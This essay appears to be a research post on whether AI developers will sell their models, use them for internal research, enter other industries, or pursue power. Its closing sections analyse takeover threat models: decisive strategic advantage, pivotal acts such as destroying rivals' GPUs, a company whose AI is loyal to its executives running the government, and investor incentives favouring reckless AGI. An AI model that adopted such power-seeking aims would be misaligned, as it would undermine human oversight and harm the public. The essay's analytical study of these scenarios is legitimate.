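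Of the twenty participants who gave a clear answer, ten expected companies to keep such models internal, four expected public release, and six had mixed views. Three of those six said it would vary by company.

This looks inconsistent with the paper's abstract, which reports that 17 of the 25 expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve systems with advanced coding or research abilities for internal use. Field and colleagues don't reconcile the two figures, but the figures seem to measure different things. The ten thought, overall, that developers would keep the models to themselves. The 17 expected a trend in that direction, which is compatible with some companies still selling the models, and they include anyone who had governments in mind. Even if all six people with mixed views expected the trend, adding them to the original ten makes only 16, so at least one of the 17 must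 have expected public release or given no clear answer to the narrower question. Half of those with a clear view is the better figure for how many expected developers to withhold research-capable models.

The interviewers also counted the transcripts that contained each argument. A participant could raise arguments on both sides.

| Argument | Transcripts |
| --- | --- |
| **For keeping models internal** | |
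| Releasing them would help competitors | 12 |
| Computing is limited, and research needs it | 10 |
| Other people might misuse or copy them | 6 |
| **For releasing them** | |
| Developers need revenue and investors | 10 |
| Governments would step in | 7 |
| Some companies' business models or cultures favour openness | 6 |
| Customers know valuable uses that developers don't | 4 |
| The knowledge would leak or others would discover it | 3 |

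The compute illustration covers the two most common reasons for keeping a model. But a startup founder said that holding a model back is expensive for companies that "need to raise another $20 billion every year". A researcher at a frontier company thought the government would intervene and the FBI would raid a developer that kept such a model to itself.

These counts are useful for seeing which arguments participants made, but they are poor evidence of how widely each argument is held. The sample was not random, and because the team looked for people who write about self-improving AI, it probably included more than the usual share who take it seriously. One author developed the codes alone, and nobody measured whether a second reader would have applied them the same way. The team had Anthropic's Claude classify participants' overall positions from the transcripts, one transcript at a time.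 A difference of 12 to 10 therefore means very little.

The definition matters more, because the participants were answering about systems "able to meaningfully contribute to the development of frontier AI models", and developers already sell such systems. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement* that Claude writes more than 80% of the code Anthropic adds to its codebase. Anyone with a subscription can use Claude to write code too. The ten participants who expected secrecy were therefore either wrong about this stage of automation or thinking of something closer to a complete AI researcher.

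### Where most of the value lies

In *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025), written for the research organisation Epoch AI, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argue that research accounts for a fairly small part of economic growth, and that AI will contribute more by doing ordinary jobs across the economy. They also doubt that research will be among the first jobs to be automated. A researcher does much more than reason abstractly, so an AI that could completely replace one could probably replace many other workers too.

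If they are right, p grows at least as fast as v, and the third row of the compute table is the realistic one. A model that can replace AI researchers can also replace accountants and engineers, and their employers will pay for it.

However, their argument is about AI's value to the economy, while a developer cares about how much of that value it can keep. Broad automation might be worth trillions of dollars to employers but earn developers only a thin margin if several of them offer it. AI research is also unusual because a small number of people improve a product that every other industry might use. Even if AI research were a tiny part of AI's total value, it could still be the best use of an additional chip.

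Erdil and Barnett do identify a limit on v. A better model is worth nothing to its developer until somebody uses it for something besides building the next model. The value of research therefore depends on later sales, or on whatever else the developer plans to do with the result. If broad automation is slow or unprofitable, the research that led to it loses value too.

### How strong the research feedback loop is

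The size of v depends on how much a better model speeds up work on its successor. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, estimate this effect and ask when it would become self-sustaining, meaning progress would keep accelerating without more researchers or chips.

Their basic model tracks algorithmic efficiency, which is higher when it takes less computing to train a model of a given ability. It uses elasticities, each of which is the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. The loop is self-sustaining if

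a + b × c > 1,

where a is the effect of existing efficiency on the rate of new improvements, b is the effect of AI capability on that rate, and c is the effect of efficiency on capability. In traditional industries a is well below 1, because new ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out. The product b × c is the contribution of AI. If a were 0.4, for example, b × c would have to exceed 0.6.

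Cunningham and colleagues measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index and calculate that the loop becomes self-sustaining if each additional point makes AI research at least 15% more productive. From reports of how much AI helps engineers, they estimate that the gain per point has been about 9% since coding agents appeared. They call the calculation rough and say the gain per point has been rising, so they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

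A developer has good reason to use its model for research even without a self-sustaining loop. If each point of improvement in the model raises research productivity by 9%, a model ten points better makes research about 2.4 times as productive (1.09 to the tenth power). At 15% a point, research would be about four times as productive. A company would highly value more than doubling its research output, even if progress then slowed again. Crossing the threshold for a self-sustaining loop would matter more for [how far the leading developer could pull ahead](#) than for whether internal use is worthwhile.

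The gains could also stall. Suppose training requires two processes that each use 50 units of computing, and AI cuts one of them to 5. The total falls from 100 units to 55, but further improvements to that process can never bring it below 50. Cunningham and colleagues call this kind of burst of progress a growth spurt, and expect AI to help most where results are easy to check. Fifteen participants in the interview study made a related distinction between carrying out research and having good ideas for it, and often expected the ideas to be harder to automate.

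*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models the same feedback with a reproduction number, like the one epidemiologists use for a disease. If the number is above 1, each improvement leads to larger ones in later generations of models, and if it is below 1, the effect dies out. In the paper's model, the number need not pass 1 at any particular level of capability, and it can do so before anyone sees progress speed up. Progress can also be rapid while the number is still below 1. A developer could therefore overestimate or underestimate its own model's value for research.

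Developers' own measures are inconclusive. Nolan reports that Anthropic's engineers ship about eight times as much code per quarter as they did before 2025, but code is an input to research, so eight times as much need not produce eight times as many discoveries. In an amended share prospectus, Anthropic said it may soon reach its own threshold of "sharply accelerated AI-driven progress", according to UA.News' *Anthropic may near AI self-improvement threshold*. It had not found that any current model exceeded the threshold, and it admitted it had not always noticed past accelerations immediately.

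### How Anthropic divides its computing

The latest published split of computing between research and customers also comes from Anthropic, which spent $8.95 billion on computing in the first half of 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) calculates the split from the company's prospectus.

| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
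| Revenue | $1.16 billion | $16.29 billion |
| All computing | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion |
| Serving paying customers | $1.02 billion (at most 44%) | $2.38 billion (at most 27%) |
| Training, research and internal use (estimated) | at least $1.20 billion | at least $5.93 billion |

Anthropic says that customers have consistently wanted more computing than it had, and that it runs all its computing as a single shared resource, so it could presumably have served more customers by doing less research. Revenue per dollar spent on serving customers rose from about $1.14 to $6.84, yet the share of computing that went to customers fell. In the illustration's terms, p rose sixfold and Anthropic still moved towards research, which makes sense if it thought v had risen even more.

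That is only one interpretation. The $6.84 is an average, and the next customer might have paid much less. More importantly, the research figure combines spending on training new models, running experiments and using Claude for work inside the company. Much of it pays for models that Anthropic intends to sell. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on how much developers spend on running models for research, which would be the most direct measure of how valuable the models are to the developers themselves.

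Anthropic's plans do point towards research. According to Zvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Anthropic makes recursive self-improvement the core of its business plan in the prospectus and warns that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this.

But Anthropic also has enormous bills. By November 2026 it had $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, with $70.7 billion due in the year to September 2027, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). Its third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, or about $67 billion at an annual rate. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) estimates that annual revenue will have to reach hundreds of billions of dollars to recoup its computing spending.

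Older or distilled models could bring in some of that money while the developer kept its best model in-house. How long this would work depends on how quickly customers leave for something better. Anthropic doesn't seem to expect them to wait. According to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*, the company says in its draft prospectus that new models drive usage and revenue, and that it needs a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases to remain competitive.

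## The case for using the model to enter other industries

A developer that needs revenue can earn it without selling access to its model. It can use the model to write software or design drugs to sell, or to trade shares. If the model is capable enough, this may earn far more than renting it to companies that would do the same things.

### Selling the work instead of the model

Suppose a business will pay $150,000 for a custom app. A software company pays programmers $100,000 to direct a model, pays the model's developer $5,000 for access, and keeps $45,000. To replace the software company, the developer would need the same programmers and someone who knows how to manage them. It might earn the $45,000, but only by starting an ordinary software company.

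If a better model can build the app from a plain description, the software company adds little more than a salesperson would, yet it still keeps $145,000. The AI developer could build the app itself and keep that money.

But the software company wouldn't keep such a margin for long. Anyone who can describe an app could buy access and start selling apps, and competition would push the price down towards $5,000. Most of the benefit would go to the businesses that want apps. The developer can prevent this by raising the price of access, or by withholding the model and selling apps itself. Raising the price is difficult if every customer pays the same rate, because a rate high enough to capture the value of an app would drive away people who use the model to summarise their email. Withholding the model avoids that problem and makes it harder for rivals to distil the model.

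An AI developer has more reason to replace its customers as its models need less direction from skilled people, provided that no competitor sells a model that can do the same job.

Customers may continue to contribute more than the example assumes. Tech.eu's *Devotion AI Labs emerges from stealth to rethink enterprise AI* (2026) reports that the start-up's founders think much of what an organisation knows is specific to its people and never reaches the model. As evidence of a problem, the article cites a McKinsey survey in which 80% of executives said AI had made them more productive, but only 37% said it had added to their organisation's earnings. The founders sell software that learns such knowledge, so they have a commercial interest in this view. The survey result could also mean that competition led companies to pass the savings on to customers. And if the knowledge is merely unwritten,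 a model that can watch people work may eventually learn it.

### An edge that shrinks when others share it

In some businesses, most clearly share trading, an advantage is worth less in total when more people have it. Suppose someone uses a model to discover that a company's shares are $2 too cheap, and that every million shares bought raises the price by one cent. For simplicity, all buyers pay the final price.

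If only one firm knows, it does best to buy 100 million shares. The price rises by $1, and the firm makes the remaining $1 on each share, or $100 million. If two firms know, each buys about 67 million shares and makes about $44 million. Together they make about $89 million, less than one firm would make alone. Ten firms would make about $33 million in total.

A developer that sold the model to ten trading firms could therefore collect at most $33 million from this discovery, even if it took all their profits. If it kept the model and was the only one trading on the discovery, it would make $100 million.

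The developer could also sell the discovery to a single firm for nearly $100 million, without running a trading desk. But a trading tip is hard to sell. In *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, Arrow (1962) pointed out that a buyer doesn't know what information is worth until it has it, and by then it no longer needs to pay. A developer with a long record of good tips could get around this, since buyers would know what its tips are usually worth.

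Most work, unlike trading, doesn't lose its value when others use the same model. If a second hospital starts using a model to write discharge letters, the first hospital's letters are as useful as before. The argument from trading applies to discoveries that reward whoever acts on them first, including some patents, but it gives a developer no reason to stop serving hospitals.

### What access would have to earn

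Some people expect developers to enter other industries because selling access to their models may not earn enough. In *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?* (2026), Peterson calculates that OpenAI and Anthropic would need combined revenue of about $5.4 trillion a year within ten years to justify the valuations under discussion in autumn 2026 ($1.43 trillion for OpenAI and $2 trillion for Anthropic). This assumes that investors require a 15% annual return and that the companies eventually keep 25% of revenue as cash. If investors require 10% and the companies keep 40%, the required revenue falls to $1.4 trillion a year.

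The higher figure exceeds the $5 trillion that the world spends on AI software and services in Peterson's middle scenario for 2036. The lower figure is 28% of that spending, which is hard to reach but possible. High valuations don't prove that developers have another source of income, because investors may be paying too much. Peterson says he can't tell what investors expected.

AFP's *Chinese AI drives price competition among US labs* (2026) reported in August that cheap and capable Chinese models were pushing American developers to charge less. Peterson cites data from Vercel, a cloud platform, where the amount of text processed by OpenAI's models nearly doubled between June and July 2026, but the value of that text at published prices rose by only about 15%.

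Some industries are too small to fill the gap. Accenture, one of the world's biggest consulting companies, generated $10.9 billion in cash in its 2025 financial year. Even at the lower valuations of their spring funding rounds, OpenAI and Anthropic would each need at least $330 billion a year by the end of Peterson's main calculation. A consulting business as large as Accenture would supply about 3% of that.

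### When to share a better method

Economists have long studied the closely related question of whether the owner of a better production method should use it exclusively or license it to competitors. The answer depends on how much better the method is.

Take two firms that make the same product. If they make Q units in total, each unit sells for

P = 100 − Q.

At first a unit costs either firm 60 to make. Each firm chooses its output to maximise its own profit given what the other produces, which economists call Cournot competition. As long as both firms stay in the market, a firm with unit cost c and a rival with unit cost d produces

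(100 − 2c + d) / 3

units, and its profit is the square of that number. With both costs at 60, each firm makes 13.3 units and earns about 178.

Now one firm finds a method that cuts its cost to 40. If it keeps the method to itself, it makes 26.7 units and earns about 711, while the rival makes 6.7 units and earns about 44.

Suppose the owner instead licenses the method for a royalty of 20 on every unit the rival sells. The rival's cost is now 40 plus the royalty, which is 60 again, so the rival still makes 6.7 units and is no worse off. The owner earns the same 711 from its own sales and another 133 in royalties, for a total of 844, so it should license the method.

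If the new method cuts the cost to 10, the owner should not license it. A monopolist with that cost would charge 55, halfway between 10 and 100. The rival's cost is 60, so it can't make a profit at that price and leaves the market. The owner sells 45 units at a margin of 45 and earns 2,025. That is the most anyone with that cost could earn from this market, so no licence would earn the owner more than exclusive use.

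An innovation this large is called drastic, meaning its owner can charge the full monopoly price and rivals using the old method still can't compete. The monopoly price is (100 + c) / 2, which is 60 when c is 20, so the innovation in this example becomes drastic at a unit cost of 20.

| Owner's new unit cost | Profit from exclusive use | Profit with a royalty equal to the cost saving | Profit with the largest one-off fee the rival would pay |
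| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 400 | 500 | 456 |
| 40 | 711 | 844 | 756 |
| 30 | 1,111 | 1,211 | 1,078 |
| 20 | 1,600 | 1,600 (rival sells nothing) | 1,422 |
| 10 | 2,025 | 2,025 (rival sells nothing) | 1,800 |

Whether licensing is worthwhile also depends on the form of payment. *On the Licensing of Innovations* (Katz and Shapiro, 1985) finds that, under a one-off fee, the owner of a major innovation won't license it, while equally efficient firms tend to license minor ones. In the example, a fee stops being worthwhile once the new cost drops below about 33. A royalty remains worthwhile down to 20, because it leaves the rival with higher costs than the owner. *Fee versus royalty licensing in a Cournot duopoly model* (Wang, 1998) gives this reason for preferring royalties when an innovation isn't drastic. *Patent licensing in a Cournot oligopoly* (Sen and Tauman, 2018) extends the main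 result to more firms and other demand curves: an owner that competes in the market gains from licensing a non-drastic innovation, but can't improve on exclusive use of a drastic one.

These economists were writing about patents, so applying their results to AI is an extrapolation. A powerful model resembles a better production method, and a more capable model should cut costs further. How far costs can fall depends on how much of the cost pays for thinking. If 20 of the original 60 pays for work a model could do and 40 pays for materials and machinery, even a free model leaves the cost at 40, and the developer should license. If 45 of the 60 pays for work a model could do, a free model cuts the cost to 15 and the innovation is drastic.

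A human-level model could therefore be a drastic innovation in software or tax advice but only a modest one in cement, where cheap labour alone could never cut costs enough. If a superintelligent model could also redesign the kiln so that materials and fuel cost half as much, it would be a drastic innovation in cement too.

### Selling to an industry without joining it

The duopoly result applies to an owner that already competes with its licensee, but an AI developer is an outsider in most industries. Arrow showed that an outsider can earn as much from royalties as a monopolist would gain from using the invention, if many firms compete to use it.

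Suppose that many firms make the product in the example, all at a cost of 60, and an outside inventor has the method that cuts the cost to 10. The inventor charges every firm a royalty of 45 per unit. Competition keeps the price at 10 + 45 = 55, customers buy 45 units, and the inventor collects 45 × 45 = 2,025. The inventor earns as much as a monopolist with the method would, without having to make the product.

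In practice, the inventor might make the product less efficiently than the existing firms do. If each unit costs the inventor 20 to make instead of 10, even driving every other firm out of the industry would earn it only 1,600, which is 425 less than licensing would.

*Profiting from technological innovation* (Teece, 1986) explains why outsiders often have this disadvantage. Besides an invention, a business needs complementary assets such as factories, distribution and trained service staff. If others can easily imitate the invention, the profits may go to whoever owns those assets. *Capturing Value from Technological Innovation*, also by Teece, gives the example of the CAT scanner. It was developed by EMI, a British company whose other products included records and films, but competitors ended up with most of the benefit.

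Peterson applies this idea to AI developers. In one project, OpenAI's GPT-5 proposed experiments in making proteins, and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks ran them in its automated laboratory. The companies reported cutting the cost of producing one protein by 40%. Ginkgo now sells a product that came out of the work. Neither company has disclosed whether OpenAI gets a share.

Royalties also have to be enforceable, and charging by the amount of text processed only sometimes substitutes for them. If every unit of the product uses the model, as with answering customers' calls, a markup on text works much like a royalty. But a manufacturer that needs one design can pay once and use it for decades. In January 2026, according to Peterson, OpenAI's finance chief proposed licences and payment by results for scientific work. The developer would then have to audit the customer's sales and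 prove that its model made the discovery. If it can't, it may have to enter the industry itself to collect much of the discovery's value.

### Big Technology's rule

Big Technology advises developers to sell access when their lead is long and to keep their strongest model in-house when it is narrow. Licensing theory seems to imply the opposite, since in the duopoly the owner keeps a large advantage to itself and licenses a small one.

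Part of the conflict disappears because the two advantages are over different companies. Big Technology means a lead over other AI developers, while the advantage in the duopoly is over a company selling the same final product. A developer far ahead of other developers can sell to banks and chemical companies that don't compete with it. Like Arrow's outside inventor, it can earn as much by selling to them as it would by entering their industries.

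When developers have equally good models, none of them can charge much for access. Big Technology expects five to seven developers at the top, partly because Google, Meta and SpaceX can compete without needing an immediate profit. It argues that most profits in such a market will go to the companies with the best products and those that own the computing power to run them. This is consistent with the duopoly, where a method that everyone already has earns no royalty. But products also earn little if everyone's are equally good, so a developer would still need some other advantage, such as an established group of users.

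The conflict over narrow leads is real. Suppose a rival's model lets any firm make the product for 45, and the leading developer's model cuts the cost to 40. If the developer competes in this market, it still earns more by licensing its model at a royalty of 5 (about 553) than by keeping the model for its own use (about 469).

Big Technology's advice must therefore depend on something the duopoly example leaves out, most plausibly time. A royalty disappears when competitors catch up, but a software product launched six months early may keep many of its users. Selling access may also help competitors catch up sooner. In the example, the licence adds about 83, so the developer should keep the model to itself if that protects more than 83 in later profits. This might easily be true in software, but not in drugs, where trials take longer than any such lead would last.

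The advice to sell with a long lead is limited too, because it assumes that customers own complementary assets the developer can't cheaply acquire. If a superintelligent model could design a factory, hire the builders and negotiate with suppliers, customers' advantage in production would shrink, and the developer would have less reason to leave the industry to others.

### Why shopping centres don't run the shops

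Supporters of selling access ask why an AI developer should behave differently from a company that owns a shopping centre. The company could run all the shops, but it usually leases the space because shopkeepers know their trades better and many shops have thin margins. It can still collect much of the profit through rent, which sometimes includes a percentage of sales, much like a royalty.

A developer differs from a shopping-centre landlord in two ways that strengthen the case for entering other industries. Once its model has acquired expertise, the developer may be able to copy that expertise, whereas a landlord can't become a good shopkeeper by copying itself. Selling access to a model may also help others build a rival one, while leasing a unit to a shoe shop doesn't help anyone build a rival shopping centre. Neither difference removes the other costs of entering an industry.

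The first is capital. Suppose that a model finds a promising drug, that trials cost $500 million upfront and take eight years, and that an approved drug is worth $6 billion. If one in ten of these drugs succeeds, the expected payoff is $600 million in eight years. For a company whose investors require 15% a year, that is worth only about $196 million today, so the developer would lose money. The trials become profitable only if the chance of success is above about one in four. Finding candidates faster doesn't help unless they are also better. A superintelligent model that raised the chance of success to one in two would make the payoff worth about $981 million today, nearly twice the cost.

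Regulation adds to the delay. A drug needs approval and a bank needs a licence, however capable the model behind them is. The company that sells a product is also more likely to be sued if the product causes harm than a company that only supplies the model.

Customers may leave as well. A drug company that uses a model every day reveals a lot about its research to the developer, and it will be reluctant to share this if the developer sells competing drugs. Suppose a developer has $60 billion a year in revenue from access, keeps half of it after running costs, and can earn $2 billion a year by entering a new industry. Entering loses money if it drives away more than about 7% of the access revenue.

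Some customers have already shown that they can leave. *AI model costs are pushing startups towards cheaper open weights* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the cost of AI models cut the margins of Harvey, which sells AI tools to lawyers, from about 50% to minus 50% by June 2026. Harvey's margins became positive again after it built its own model on Kimi K3, a Chinese model that anyone can download. Peterson gives another example, the robot maker Figure, which decided that OpenAI's interests were too broad for a company that needed models designed for its robots.

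*The Inference Bottleneck* (2026) models a company that sells app makers access to its AI while competing against them with its own app. The company can hold back competitors without charging them more, for instance by giving its own app faster service. Economists call this non-price foreclosure, and competition authorities may well object to it. The analysis assumes a single supplier, so it applies best to customers who can't leave because they have designed their products around one company's AI. Software that switches between AI models makes this dependence less common.

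A developer that enters an industry also limits its own options. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) compares separate companies with a merged one. The merged company pays no internal licence fee, so it has more reason to adapt its business to the model. But if it must always use its own model, it can't switch when a competitor's model becomes better. A developer with a narrow lead would run that risk every few months.

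### What developers have tried so far

AI developers have begun to enter their customers' industries, mostly software, business services and drug discovery. In software, OpenAI has added its programming tool to ChatGPT, and Anthropic sells products to programmers and designers.

Their moves into services go further. Peterson lists OpenAI's stake, announced in December 2025, in Thrive Holdings, which owns service businesses. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that it would own most of a separate OpenAI Deployment Company, and Anthropic announced a services company with Blackstone, Goldman Sachs and another investment firm. Anthropic has also committed $100 million to train 10,000 engineers to work with customers by the end of 2027. These companies may take business from consultants, but they also increase sales of access to the developers' models by helping customers install AI, so they are weak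 evidence that developers want to replace their customers.

The evidence from drug discovery is stronger. In April 2026 Anthropic bought Coefficient Bio, a start-up with fewer than ten employees, reportedly for about $400 million in shares. *Anthropic's $400M acquisition of Coefficient Bio signals a deeper push* (Buntz, 2026) put the price at roughly 0.1% of Anthropic's value. BioSpace's *AI Giant Anthropic Leans Into Life Sciences With $400M Coefficient Bio Catch* noted that the drug companies Sanofi, Novo Nordisk and AbbVie already used Claude.

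By September Anthropic also had a laboratory for physical experiments, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic quietly sets up biology lab as it ramps AI drug program* (2026). A spokesperson said it wasn't specifically for drug discovery. The next month, Anthropic's *Early progress on accelerating drug development with Claude* (2026) announced partnerships with six organisations, including Bristol Myers Squibb. It also announced Anthropic's own drug programs, including some for rare childhood forms of muscular dystrophy.

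So far Anthropic has mostly avoided competing with its customers. The Korea Times reports that the company is focusing on diseases the industry neglects and does not plan to run clinical trials for now. If one of its drugs succeeds, someone else will have to supply the complementary assets. Isomorphic Labs, a spin-out from Google DeepMind, has gone further, with 17 candidate drugs in development, but it too expects pharmaceutical companies to turn them into medicines, according to Hindustan Times' *AI companies want to become frontier scientific researchers*.

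Profit from drugs may not be the main motive. Anthropic's stated reason for joining real drug programs is that this is the best way to find out what slows them down (Udinmwen, 2026, *Anthropic’s Claude slashes pharmaceutical document review times by 89%*). Hindustan Times suggests that developers do science chiefly because it improves their models. Developers are running out of tests that are hard enough, and unsolved scientific problems provide new ones. The article also observes that developers are content to sell to accountants and media companies without entering those businesses. If selling the model's work were already much more profitable than selling access to the model, accountancy would be an easier place to start than medicine, since it needs no laboratory or clinical trials.

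## When the aim may shift from profit to power

Selling access, improving the model and entering other industries all earn money. Money is useful only while courts enforce contracts and owners can keep what they buy. A human-level model doesn't threaten either condition, because it supplies labour to existing institutions. A thousand AI lawyers could file more paperwork than an opponent could handle, but a judge would still decide the case and the police would still enforce the judgment.

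A model far more capable than any person or organisation might let its owner ignore the judgment. If so, superintelligence changes what a developer can aim for as well as how much it can earn.

### A lead that ends the race

Bostrom made the best-known version of this argument in chapter 5 of *Superintelligence*. He asks whether one AI project could gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to dominate the world.

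1. At some point AI does most of the work of improving AI. Bostrom calls this the crossover, and he expects progress to speed up sharply after it.
2. The project that reaches the crossover first pulls away from the others, so a lead of a few months turns into a very large gap in capability.
3. A superintelligence is good at the things that decide conflicts, including strategy, persuasion, hacking and weapons research.
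4. The leader can therefore disable its rivals before they catch up, which makes a temporary lead permanent.

In Bostrom's example, going from human level to superintelligence takes a year, with nine months before the crossover and three after it. The leader starts six months ahead and reaches superintelligence in month 12. The second project reaches the crossover in month 15, so the leader has three months to stop it before then. This assumes that the second project can't copy or steal the leader's methods.

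Bostrom calls the possible result a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. It could be a dictatorship, a democracy, or a set of self-enforcing global rules.

A very capable AI doesn't automatically give anyone this advantage. In *Superintelligence 7*, a reading-group guide to the chapter, Katja Grace (2014) writes that copies of one AI could outproduce the rest of humanity without making anyone dominant, if many people controlled them. A developer that sells unrestricted access to its best model gives away some of the advantage it would need to become dominant. Grace doubts that developers will agonise over whether to sell their AI or keep it to themselves, because she expects one option to be obviously better in the circumstances. For example, she thinks a lone inventor of writing should probably not have kept it to themselves to try to seize power.

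In a guest contribution to the guide, the AI researcher Paul Christiano argued that developers will normally sell their technology. Small groups usually sell or lease what they invent because a technology is more useful when more people use it. War is a partial exception because a sale may arm the enemy. Christiano estimated that a team with a $1 billion budget would have to become about 10,000 times as productive to outcompete the rest of the world, which he thought conceivable but unlikely.

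Budgets have grown a lot since 2014. Anthropic spent about $9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026. At that rate, $18 billion a year, a developer would need a gain of roughly 560-fold to reach the same output.

One participant objected that a project only has to beat the world's armed forces, which are much smaller than the world economy. Christiano replied that a 1,000-fold gain would still leave his $1 billion team smaller than the world's militaries. He also thought governments were more likely to confiscate a dominant company's assets than the company was to seize anyone else's. AI Impacts' *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* describes a related objection, that other projects will be only slightly behind the leader and that coalitions will form against it.

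### Why its holder might not use it

The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949. Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover*, a summary of Bostrom's chapter, recounts two proposals for exploiting this monopoly. The mathematician John von Neumann and, at times, the philosopher Bertrand Russell favoured threatening or attacking the Soviet Union before it could build a bomb. The gentler Baruch plan of 1946 would have put nuclear technology under an international agency and removed the great powers' vetoes on nuclear matters. Stalin rejected it because his side could easily be outvoted.

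The Americans may not have had a decisive advantage. A participant in the reading group noted that the Soviet Union had recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942, and doubted that losing a few cities would have crippled it. A country or company in this position has to act without knowing whether its advantage is decisive.

Bostrom gives other reasons for restraint. People usually value a second fortune less than the first, so they won't bet everything they own on an even chance of doubling it. Many follow moral rules or are satisfied once they have enough. Conquest also kills people and costs a lot of money.

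Conspirators also have to fear each other. Bostrom imagines 100 people who could seize power. Sixty of them could cut out the other 40, but then 35 of the 60 could cut out the remaining 25, and so on. Each of the 100 has a reason to keep to the existing rules, since any of them might be cut out next.

Bostrom thinks these reasons would restrain an AI acting for itself much less than they restrain people. But a developer is a group of people, so most of the reasons still apply to it. Superintelligence most clearly reduces the losses involved in conquest. If a country could disarm all the others at the press of a button, with nobody hurt, Bostrom thinks a first strike would be far more tempting. A superintelligent adviser might also reduce the uncertainty about whether the attempt would work. Neither change makes the company's owners more willing to risk what they already have.

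### Dependence and weapons

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher on AI risk, applied the argument to today's companies in a 2026 essay on the blog Planned Obsolescence. She starts by arguing that people will increasingly need AI to protect them from AI, just as police need cars to catch criminals in cars. Software companies already need it to find security flaws before attackers do. Auditors may need it to detect AI-run fraud, and armies may need it to defend against other armies' AI.

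This is manageable while several companies sell similar models, as they do now. But Cotra thinks there is a good chance that a company a few months ahead when AI matches human researchers will soon have a vastly more powerful system than anyone else. No other AI would then be good enough to guard against that system, so she says we might have to rely entirely on the system to protect us from itself.

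The company could then gain power in two ways. It could sell its AI to the government until the police and armed forces could not work without it. If it had trained the AI to be loyal to the company's values or chief executive, Cotra says, it would be as if foreign double agents ran the whole government. Or the company could keep the AI to itself and use it to develop weapons that threaten the US military.

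A company could gain power by selling its best model, although most arguments about AI and power assume that it would hide it. If a government can get an adequate defence from only one company, it may have to accept whatever terms that company sets, because the company can threaten to cut off service. The threat would not work if another company sold an equally good system.

Building weapons would take longer and be harder to hide. A company would need factories, materials and test sites, or suppliers willing to provide them. Cotra says only that this is plausible and depends on how fast AI improves. She proposes, among other remedies, requiring companies to sell any model they use internally. That rule would directly prevent the second route, but would stop the first only if it came with controls on whom the AI obeys.

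### Using AI to stop other AI

A developer might also want power because it fears what others will do. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who expects advanced AI to kill everyone by default, thinks that a few months or years after one developer builds AGI, others will have systems that can destroy the world. He thinks somebody has to prevent this, and he calls an action that would do so a pivotal act. *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific* quotes the website Arbital's definition, which covers actions that "will make a large positive difference a billion years later". It also warns readers not to apply the term to actions that are merely useful.

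The usual example is destroying the world's GPUs, the chips that train and run AI models. A commenter on *Pivotal act intentions* noted that this would not be enough, because the developer would also have to stop anyone from making new ones.

Yudkowsky thinks human-level AI is too weak to stop every other dangerous AI project, and *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* quotes his reasoning and agrees with it. He argues that an AI used for this purpose would have to be weak enough to be safe without special precautions, yet strong enough to succeed. If an act within human ability were enough, people could carry it out now, but nobody has named one, so the AI must do something people can't.

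This reasoning applies less well to a large fleet than to a single system. A million human-level copies assigned to breaking into computers could do things that no existing team can. But a developer that disrupted its rivals this way would have to keep doing it, all over the world, against governments trying to stop it. It is much more plausible that a human-level fleet could delay other projects than end them.

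For a developer that accepts Yudkowsky's view, sales are mostly a distraction. It should keep its model secret and make the model as capable as it can while still controlling it, since the goal is survival rather than revenue. It would need almost the same abilities as a developer seeking conquest, and outsiders would find it very hard to tell the two apart.

*Pivotal act intentions* (2022) makes the main criticism, which is that even planning to shut down all other AGI projects by force has bad consequences well before anyone builds the AI. Competitors and governments that learn of the plan have reason to race harder or to sabotage the planner. *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* makes a similar point about the relations such a plan would create between AI laboratories and armed forces. It argues instead for many institutions working together towards the same result, but acknowledges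 that coordinating them would be very difficult.

Commenters on *Pivotal act intentions* also objected on practical grounds that an AI able to carry out such a plan safely would have to be so general and reliable that it might be about as hard to build as one people could trust with anything. One commenter thought that persuading governments might be no harder. Another replied that the act need not be military, because AI-written propaganda might achieve the same end without angering governments. But propaganda on that scale would also be an exercise of power, and governments might well be angry once they found out.

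### What investors can ignore

In 2012, the economist James Miller gave a reason to doubt that shareholders would restrain a company that risked everything for power. In *Some Economic Incentives Facing a Business*, he distinguishes three outcomes for a company whose attempt to build AGI may earn trillions or destroy the value of money.

- The company fails, and its shareholders lose their investment.
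- It succeeds and makes them rich.
- AI improves so quickly that money becomes worthless. Everyone might be dead, or so well supplied that old savings no longer matter, or a new ruler might have redistributed all property.

An investor choosing between this company's shares and a government bond needs to consider only the relative odds of failure and riches, because the last outcome would make both investments worthless.

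Suppose a $100 bond pays $110 as long as money keeps its value. A share in the company pays $250 if the company succeeds and nothing if it fails. The company can follow one of three plans.

| Plan | Riches | Failure | Money becomes worthless | Average payout per share if money keeps its value | Most an investor would pay for a share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cautious | 30% | 70% | 0% | $75 | $68 |
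| Risky | 30% | 10% | 60% | $188 | $170 |
| Reckless | 10% | 2% | 88% | $208 | $189 |

Under the cautious plan, the company can't sell shares at $100. The risky plan is no more likely to make anyone rich, but it replaces most of the failures with outcomes where money is worthless, so investors will pay $170. The reckless plan cuts the chance of riches by two-thirds and probably ends the economy, yet its shares are worth the most. In Miller's own example, in *Singularity Hypotheses*, investors are equally happy with a 50% chance of riches and a 1% chance, as long as the company is exactly as likely to fail while money still has value as it is to make them rich.

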